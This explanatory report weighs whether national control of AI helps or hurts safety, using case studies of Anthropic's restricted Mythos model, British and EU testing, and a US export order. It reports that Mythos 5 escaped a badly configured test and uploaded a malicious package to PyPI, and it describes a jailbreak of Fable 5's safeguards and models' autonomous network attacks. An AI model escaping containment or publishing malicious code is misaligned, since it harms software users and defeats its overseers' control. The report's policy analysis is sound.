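# AI sovereignty and AI safety: whether national control over AI helps or hinders safety

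## What AI sovereignty is and how it could help or harm safety

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to decide who builds the AI it depends on, how people use that AI and what rules it must meet. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, trace the idea to China's policy of "cyber sovereignty", set out in a 2010 white paper, and to the European Union's later push for "digital sovereignty". Those policies dealt mainly with online content and data. Governments now claim similar authority over everything an AI system needs to run. Some want security, some want income or influence over international rules, and many want models that work properly in their own languages.

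AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI. People who study AI sovereignty and AI safety disagree about whether the two aims are compatible. Some argue that a state cannot protect its public from a system it can neither inspect nor switch off. Others expect national control to turn AI into a contest between states that would weaken safety.

### The AI stack, and how much of it a country needs

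Writers on the subject usually start from the "AI stack", the layers an AI system needs: energy, chips, data centres, data, skilled people, models and applications. They divide it differently, however. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) counts eight layers, including a country's AI-safety frameworks. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) count 14 layers and 137 elements. Dividing the stack more finely makes it harder to believe that one country could control every part.

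*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Kevin Frazier, 2025) distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which every layer of the stack is domestic, from a weak form in which trusted allies may control some of it. Most countries have so far settled for the weak form, running American chips from Nvidia or Chinese models that anyone can download. Even the United States falls short of the strong form. It hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Tanner and colleagues conclude that a fully domestic stack is out of reach for almost any country. Strong sovereignty is therefore better understood as a goal countries can move towards than as something any of them has achieved.

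Most governments may not want to go that far. After a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance suggested in a memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, that the term be read as "AI agency", meaning a country's ability to make choices in its own interest and carry them out. On this reading, a government can buy most of its AI abroad and still be fairly sovereign, as long as it has alternatives to its current suppliers.

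### Owning, regulating and having access

"AI sovereignty" can mean owning AI infrastructure and models, having legal authority over the foreign companies that supply them, or having secure access to what those companies sell. Using one term for all three causes much of the confusion about sovereignty. A country can have any one of them without the others.

Ownership gives a government less control than it appears to. Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one position involves production on Swiss soil. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. They stress that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control. An owner can also depend on the seller. In *AI and sovereignty*, Allas (2026) gives the example of Britain's F-35 fighter jets. Britain owns the aircraft and there is no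 "off switch" in Washington, but the US could withhold software updates and spare parts, and the fleet would slowly get worse.

Legal authority means that a government can demand information from a foreign supplier, fine it or bar its product. Keeping data inside the country does not guarantee control over it. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that foreigners can still manage data that the law requires companies to store domestically, and that such a law does not reduce dependence on foreign cloud services or on models that someone else trained.

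Secure access matters most to countries that will never build a leading model. The firmest version is "assured access", a binding promise that a country may keep using a foreign supplier's best models or chips. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance expects countries to seek such promises and to build some domestic capacity in case the promises fail. How much they need depends on which tasks require a frontier model (one of the most capable) and which can use a cheaper one, a question many national strategies leave open.

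These powers affect safety in very different ways. A government that owns the data centre can shut the system down. A government with legal authority can demand test results from the developer, provided the developer cares enough about that country's market to comply. Guaranteed access lets a country's hospitals and cyber defenders use a model, but doesn't by itself give anyone the right to inspect it.

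### How the world's compute divides

Compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, is one of the easier layers to measure. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put the US share of the world total at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. The US and Chinese figures match those that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, gave for May 2025. Epoch AI compiled its figures from a list of known computing clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced the list, estimated that it covered only 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity.

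In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* added a better estimate, based on customs records. This method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Of all the AI compute that countries have acquired since 2022, 72 per cent ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has a larger share of the number of chips, about 18 per cent, but many of them are weaker models.

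China's share is hard to pin down because smugglers bring in many chips. Epoch AI estimates that they had moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate would be about a third of all Chinese compute. The EU's 5 per cent comes from the 2025 report and was measured differently from the customs figures, so the two are not directly comparable.

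Ownership of compute matters as well as its location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. This figure measures who owns the chips, not where they are, so its closeness to the 72 per cent above is a coincidence. A Microsoft data centre in Germany would add to Germany's share by location and to the American companies' share by ownership. A country that attracts such a data centre gains some legal authority over it and perhaps some bargaining power, but not ownership.

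### Safety goals that pull apart

This report covers four kinds of harm from AI. The first is catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to make a biological weapon or bring down a power grid. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people running them and cannot be stopped. The third is accidents caused by racing, when developers cut testing short because they fear being overtaken. The fourth is abuse of a powerful AI by the company or government that controls it.

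A policy can reduce one of these harms while increasing another. Concentration of capability, meaning that a few companies or states hold the most powerful AI, limits misuse but is itself a danger. Suppose that two companies have a model that can break into almost any bank. If nobody else gets it, few people can misuse it, but those companies and their government hold a power that no outsider can check. If the companies publish the model's weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone run and alter a copy), they lose their exclusive control, but every criminal group can use the model.

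*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility (2026)* gives a reason to worry about the second effect even if every model behaves well. Institutions tend to send more and more of their important decisions through whichever system handles them most efficiently, until the authority to decide and the means to act end up in one place. The paper is about human control over machines rather than rivalry between nations, but its reasoning also applies to a world in which most governments run their affairs on the models of two or three foreign companies.

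More national control does not necessarily solve this problem. It gives more countries AI capability, but within a country it may leave one ministry or one favoured company in charge. Tanner and colleagues warn that states can use sovereign AI systems for "digital authoritarianism". Citizens of such a state may be safer using AI from a foreign supplier.

### Why sovereignty might make AI safer

The case for sovereignty is that a government can test, regulate and stop only the AI systems it controls or at least understands. Belli therefore defines AI sovereignty as the capacity to "understand, develop, and regulate" AI systems, and he treats scientific and institutional skill as at least as important as formal legal power. Singh and Sengupta add that models change after release, as suppliers update them and train them further on users' feedback. A government that tested a foreign model in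 March may be relying on a rather different one by June. To keep up, it needs permanent staff who can audit and adapt models.

This argument is more persuasive about the need to understand AI than about the need to own it. A public testing body can learn a good deal about a foreign model if the developer gives it access. The argument supports building AI at home only if developers shut out foreign testers when it matters, or if a country with no AI industry cannot find people good enough to do the testing. Both are empirical claims, and the argument would be stronger if governments with their own models or strong legal powers turned out to catch and stop dangers that other governments missed.

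Another argument is that several suppliers check one another. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four options for countries that have economic or diplomatic weight but no leading AI developer. They can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources. A country that hedges can drop a supplier whose model proves unsafe or whose government makes threats. Allas compares sovereignty to insurance against an unlikely disaster, and asks how much of it is worth buying for each use. According to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, control over a scarce input, such as minerals or cheap energy, is also a deterrent, because it makes a country riskier to cut off. The country may be able to use this leverage only once,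 because suppliers will then look elsewhere for the input.

Having more suppliers helps defend against coercion and abuse. It does little against misuse, and can make misuse easier if the alternative supplier has weaker safeguards than the main one. The argument for more suppliers therefore depends on the alternatives being reasonably safe, which can't be assumed.

Another difficulty is that states often pursue AI sovereignty for reasons other than safety. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance finds that debates about sovereignty in many middle powers and emerging economies focus on dependence, and rarely on cyberattacks, biological threats or AI agents that escape control. When the US government cut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, foreign reactions focused far more on Washington's "kill switch" than on what the model could do. States that build up their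 own capacity for these reasons may never use it for safety. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, sees the same concerns as an opportunity, and urges safety advocates to argue from national interests instead of global governance. The Stanford program also thinks attitudes could shift once dangerous models are widely available and a failure abroad can shut down infrastructure at home.

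### Frazier's case against

Frazier argues that the pursuit of strong sovereignty makes AI more militarised, more centralised and more dangerous. He reasons that once a government treats AI as a matter of national security, it steers development towards institutions with security clearances. The cost of chip factories and computing clusters also favours large state-backed bodies and companies close to the defence ministry. In his account, these organisations put weapons and intelligence first, so medicine and climate research get less money and fewer people, and research that used to cross borders moves into closed national laboratories. Other states respond in the same way, and their defensive measures create the hostility they all feared.

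He also thinks the weak form will not last. Once AI is central to national power, any dependence on foreigners looks like a vulnerability, so he expects countries to drift towards the strong form even if they are comfortable today.

Other sources support parts of this argument. Chatham House likewise finds that national security is a pressing reason for most countries to invest in domestic AI. *AI Sovereignty (2026)* models the process as feedback loops in which states seek control because they expect it to increase their power, and end up in strategic competition. The model is qualitative, so it shows that Frazier's spiral is internally consistent, but not that it is happening. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance (2026)* reports limited participation in joint international assessments of the most serious risks, and warns that differences between national rules may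 let people abuse dangerous technology across borders.

Still, Frazier was largely forecasting when he wrote in April 2025, based on signs such as France's promotion of its national AI company, Mistral, at the Paris summit that February. Some of what he fears also falls outside the four harms above. If defence work draws money away from hospitals, that is a serious problem, but not a safety failure in this sense. His argument is also aimed at strong sovereignty, which few governments could reach. According to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, domestic projects tend to produce cheaper models that handle several languages and suit neglected markets. Training a model like that hardly puts a country in an arms race. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) goes further and calls the arms race metaphor "actively harmful" to middle powers, because it makes their interest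 in AI look like a choice between Washington and Beijing.

The disagreement comes down to whether building at home has to crowd out cooperation. Singh and Sengupta have a model that makes the question precise. A government spends a budget on data, compute, models and "norms" (local languages and values), and this spending raises a sovereignty score $S$, with diminishing returns. The government also chooses a level of openness $O$, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full participation in foreign research, cloud services and open models. It tries to maximise

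$$W = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\,g\ln(1+kO) - \lambda p O$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight it puts on sovereignty, $g$ and $k$ set the benefits of openness, $p$ is the cost of exposure to foreigners and $\lambda$ is how much the government minds that exposure. Solving for the best level of openness gives

$$O^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,g}{\lambda p} - \frac{1}{k}$$

whenever the result lies between 0 and 1. Spending on sovereignty appears nowhere in this formula. A government can pour money into chips and models and cooperate exactly as much as before. Cooperation falls only if the government cares more about sovereignty relative to openness (a higher $\alpha$) or becomes more afraid of exposure (a higher $\lambda$). Singh and Sengupta built that separation in as an assumption, and Frazier would reject it, since on his account the building itself creates the secrecy and the fear. If he is right, states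 that invest heavily in their own AI should also share less with foreign testers and give their armed forces a larger say. The model has no term for misuse or accidents at all, which fits the complaint that planners of sovereignty seldom have them in mind.

States may still share safety research even if their rivalry escalates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* points out that no state gains when a rival loses control of a very advanced AI. Safety research that one country does alone can therefore protect the others if that country publishes the results.

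Frazier's remedies show that he does not object to domestic control as such. He would have governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, such as 5 per cent, into independent endowments for health, education and climate work, which would keep the whole AI stack under domestic control. His more ambitious proposal is a system of access agreements under which states share technology by default and must justify withholding it. Countries that wanted the most advanced capabilities would accept monitoring and regular inspections in return. The endowments would redirect some of the money without addressing the rivalry between countries. The access agreements would do more for safety because they would let outsiders see what a country is doing, but Frazier concedes that a country would have to surrender some domestic control to join them.

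## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, as seen from Britain and the EU

On 7 April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too dangerous to release. It is a general-purpose model but unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. No access agreement of the kind Frazier proposes existed then, and at first Anthropic alone chose who could use the model. Britain's testing institute published its own assessment within a week, while the EU's cybersecurity agency waited five months for access.

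### A head start for defenders

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of launching the model publicly. Selected organisations use the model to search their own software for flaws and repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. The company promised them up to $100 million worth of free use.

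The safety case for restricting the release depends on timing. An attacker can use an unknown flaw as soon as they find it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. If everyone received a powerful flaw-finding model on the same day, attackers would have the advantage, so Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first. People outside the programme also benefit, because when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, for example, a hospital in Portugal gets the update.

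By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and checking and fixing them had become the slowest step. Anthropic expected many other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so anyone who joined late would lose much of the head start. Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need tools like this.

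Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that, despite the restriction, members of a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well on many cyber tests. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* point out that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe, and suggest that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The lack of a catastrophe is a fair reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence that the caution was pointless, since only weeks had passed and defenders had spent them repairing flaws.

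Anthropic still restricts the full version. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the current model, while the public gets Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards that block or limit risky uses.

### What the British institute found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its evaluation of Mythos Preview mattered to other countries because Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the model sound formidable, and few outsiders could check the company's claims.

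The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, known as capture the flag, the model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each of those tasks tests a single skill. A real attack needs many steps in the right order, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from scouting the network to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the network's ordinary office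 systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would handle the industrial part.

In AISI's test, staff told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once it has a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, a small sample that is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent.

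In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance. The first success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports.

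AISI also compared the two companies' models directly. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert tasks and Mythos 68.6 per cent, according to Chandler (2026) in *Anthropic Denies EU Access to Claude Mythos, ChatGPT 5.5 Comes to Rescue*. Mythos had scored 73 per cent in AISI's April report, so the three-point gap means little and the two models were roughly equal.

### The EU's five-month wait

Soon after the announcement, Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's said it was discussing Mythos with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. By contrast, Anthropic said on 16 April that British banks would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

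Press reports have overstated what the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, said in public about Mythos. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* lists it among the bodies that "demanded access". Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, made no request of Anthropic in his interview of 13 May, *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (ECB, 2026). He called Mythos "a game-changer in cybersecurity" and regretted that euro area banks did not have it. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," he said, and he told the banks to search for flaws with the AI tools they already had and to fix even minor ones immediately. In August the ECB asked the heads of top banks for their plans, according to *ECB wants top bank CEOs to set out plans* (Hodge, 2026).

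The European Commission, the EU's executive, sought access to the model. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May that it had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the Commission's AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that the talks had not produced access, LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Thirty members from six political groups then called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to be given access. Anthropic declined to attend a parliamentary hearing, saying the invitation came at short notice.

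Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that at the end of May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for the model in person. Within days Anthropic offered it to ENISA. The two sides still had to agree on "secure access", according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that one open question was how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems when European staff used the model. ENISA therefore had to worry about what Anthropic would learn about it while it examined the model.

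On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. It got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sooner, within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports.

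### How much of the delay was Washington's doing

At the end of April an unnamed US official confirmed that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the programme. Lowenkron and Anderson cite a Wall Street Journal report that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work. The White House's opposition affected anyone hoping to join, and no public statement shows that Washington singled out the EU. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, told Schaefer that if Washington was restricting the EU's access, this raised "a fundamental issue for Europe's digital sovereignty".

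The evidence of Washington's role is stronger from June. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government before the expansion it announced on 2 June. Ten days later a US export-control order barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but at first Mythos 5 was available again only to approved American organisations. Washington therefore caused some of the delay over the summer. The terms of access, which ENISA and Anthropic were still negotiating, may explain some of the rest. In April and early May the choice seems to have been mainly Anthropic's.

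European law gave the Commission little leverage in the spring. Anthropic had not put Mythos on the EU market, and until 2 August the Commission could not fine a developer for withholding a model, as CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains. ENISA got access five weeks after that date. The Commission has not said whether its new powers led to that access.

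### What the EU missed

American institutions weren't guaranteed access either. In April the Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the biggest US banks to warn them about Mythos. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Fed itself then went without the model for at least three months, while other institutions started repairing their systems.

Governments without the model still knew roughly what it could do, because AISI had published its results, but they could not run it on their own systems. A French water company can install Microsoft's updates, but those updates do not fix flaws in software that the company wrote itself. Governments also could not see flaws that Glasswing members had found but not yet fixed.

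Elderson also warned that Mythos can work backwards from a published fix to the flaw it repairs, in hours rather than weeks. Each fix that comes out of Glasswing may therefore help a well-equipped attacker find the flaw, and the organisations slowest to install it become the easiest targets. The head start protects Glasswing's members first, but once attackers have similar models, it could leave slower outsiders with less time to install fixes than before.

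The EU had a substitute for much of this. In May OpenAI offered European institutions GPT-5.5-Cyber, and companies such as Deutsche Telekom and the Spanish bank BBVA were soon using GPT-5.5. AISI had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models about equally capable, so the practical loss was probably smaller than one would expect from the political row. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that companies were already repairing flaws successfully with weaker models. This supports the argument that several suppliers protect a country better than one. But the EU was lucky, because it had no control over whether OpenAI made the offer. The Commission's cybersecurity plan in July consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US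 models* (2026).

The EU could not learn from GPT-5.5 whether Mythos itself was safe. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public code library that programmers use worldwide. News of ENISA's access came out the next day. Restricting Mythos probably reduced misuse, but for five months it left the EU to judge the model from what Anthropic and the British chose to publish.

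### Why Britain could test the model

According to The Decoder, Britain got early access because developers took its testing body, AISI, seriously. No legal advantage explains the access. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £100 million in public funding, and has recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It had already tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch.

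The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff and its own safety unit, so it is not obviously smaller than AISI, but in autumn 2025 it was struggling to fill senior posts. Its hiring takes so long that candidates accept other jobs, and its pay scales are rigid, while AISI can pay more than the usual government rate. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" while AISI had a "proven track record". He thought Anthropic might be trying to limit leaks and bureaucracy by choosing only the best outside testers.

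Anthropic has not confirmed that explanation. The British government's good relations with the company may also have helped. In February 2025 the two agreed to explore how AI could improve public services. Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers, so unwillingness to deal with Brussels is a weak explanation for the difference.

This fits Belli's view that scientific skill matters to sovereignty at least as much as legal power. Britain has no leading developer of language models, yet it could assess Mythos itself and advise its companies accordingly. The EU is now trying to build a similar ability. According to Techzine, the Commission and ENISA are preparing a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026.

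### Whether sovereignty has displaced safety in Britain

AISI's success came while British ministers were talking less about safety. MLex's *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* reports that sovereignty and economic growth have become the government's main stated concerns about AI.

The first visible change came in February 2025, when the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) treated this as a significant change of approach. But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change" (*UK drops safety in AI Security Institute rebrand*, Sifted). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Computer Weekly that it had concentrated on security from the start.

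Both sides have a point. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that the government narrowed the remit by ruling out work on bias and freedom of speech. The government also added a team to study criminal misuse. Kyle (2025) explained the new name to a parliamentary committee using the examples of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which all involve people misusing AI. If the renaming made any risk a lower priority, it was more likely loss of control than cyberattacks. The Mythos evaluation can't show whether this happened, because it tested the kind of risk that the renamed institute was meant to prioritise.

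Government spending seems to favour sovereignty more clearly. The Sovereign AI Unit, which the government launched in April 2026, has £500 million, five times AISI's budget. It is part of a £2.5 billion package for AI and quantum computing, according to Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026). The unit works like a venture capital fund, buying stakes of £1 million to £10 million in British start-ups and giving them time on public supercomputers. The comparison with AISI is rough because the government may get its investments back, whereas it spends AISI's budget. The larger sum for start-ups also doesn't show that ministers took anything away from testing.

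ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains* reports that some of the unit's staff come from AISI. The UK government's *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes a competition the unit runs with the National Cyber Security Centre for tools that help organisations manage the risks of AI agents. The unit can help safety, since a country with a larger AI industry has more people who could become testers. It can also hurt safety if AISI's best evaluators leave to pick investments. Any displacement of AISI's work would show up in its staff numbers and in how early developers let it test their models. In April 2026, AISI was still among the first outside the United States to test a model that most governments could not get.

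AI minister Kanishka Narayan says the sovereignty policy aims to give Britain leverage. In an interview quoted in *Competing Views of Sovereignty*, he admitted that Britain was "not in a terrific position", with neither frontier language models nor the most important chips. It therefore needs to offer other countries something they want, in AI or elsewhere, in return for access. Good testing may be one such offer, since an independent assessment can help a developer persuade others to believe its warnings. During the Mythos episode, Britain's testers did more for the country than small stakes in start-ups could have.

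AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 either, according to an insider cited by Techzine. The June order applied to all foreign governments, so Britain was not exempt despite its skill at testing.

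## The US order that cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners in Project Glasswing on 9 June 2026, three days before the US order. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards against use in hacking.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone in response, and the controls lasted 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order gave supporters of AI sovereignty their simplest argument, which is that anyone who rents AI from abroad lets someone else decide whether to switch it off, as the University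 of Bristol says in *UK Sovereign AI*.

### From launch to restoration

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the administration's version, as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar: officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and they turned to export controls as a last resort. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a minor problem.

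Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Both models were offline that night, but older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

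On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The requirement still applied to Fable 5 and to partners abroad. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew it for both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while the company discussed their access with the government.

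### An export control on using a model

Export controls normally restrict the supply of goods, software and technical knowledge. The Commerce Department issued the order under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence from then on. The department can send such a letter without publishing a draft rule or asking for comments. It has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no other department had reviewed the order in advance (S&P Global, 2026). He said the law did not require such a review.

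Lutnick cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for that concern, but knows of no precedent for using this power to restrict every foreigner.

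It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked this power.

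The government could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that, under existing rules, giving a foreigner in the US a finished program does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can work back from the program to its source code. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which particular answers count as controlled technology if someone needs them to carry out a cyberattack. That might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak basis for blocking every use of the model.

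An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later without giving up its claim that it could issue such orders.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But the restriction also applied to foreigners inside the US, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A French engineer in Seattle, for example, lost the right to use Fable 5 while her American colleague kept it, even if both worked through the same company account. Other people reach the model through software that sends it requests automatically. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and with so little notice it could be sure of complying only by switching the models off for everyone. The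 order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which Rozenshtein warned could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness.

### The safety case for the order

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Sacks described the result as close to a working cyberweapon. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, were worried too.

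Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others also doubted the danger. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, as Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports.

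The comparison covers what Amazon's researchers did with their technique, but not what a determined attacker might have done with it. Anthropic answers that it deliberately sets Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests, so a minor bypass, or "jailbreak", gives access only to routine work. The company was much more worried about a "universal" jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of attacks, and thousands of hours of testing by the US government, Britain's AISI and others had not found one. Still, officials could not be certain on 12 June that Amazon's technique was as narrow as Anthropic said, and hundreds of millions of people could use the model, so a short pause while experts checked would have been defensible.

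But the order was badly designed for that purpose. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans could still have exploited the weakness. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users were meant to have the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards block, so a hole in those safeguards was no reason to cut them off. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was difficult to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

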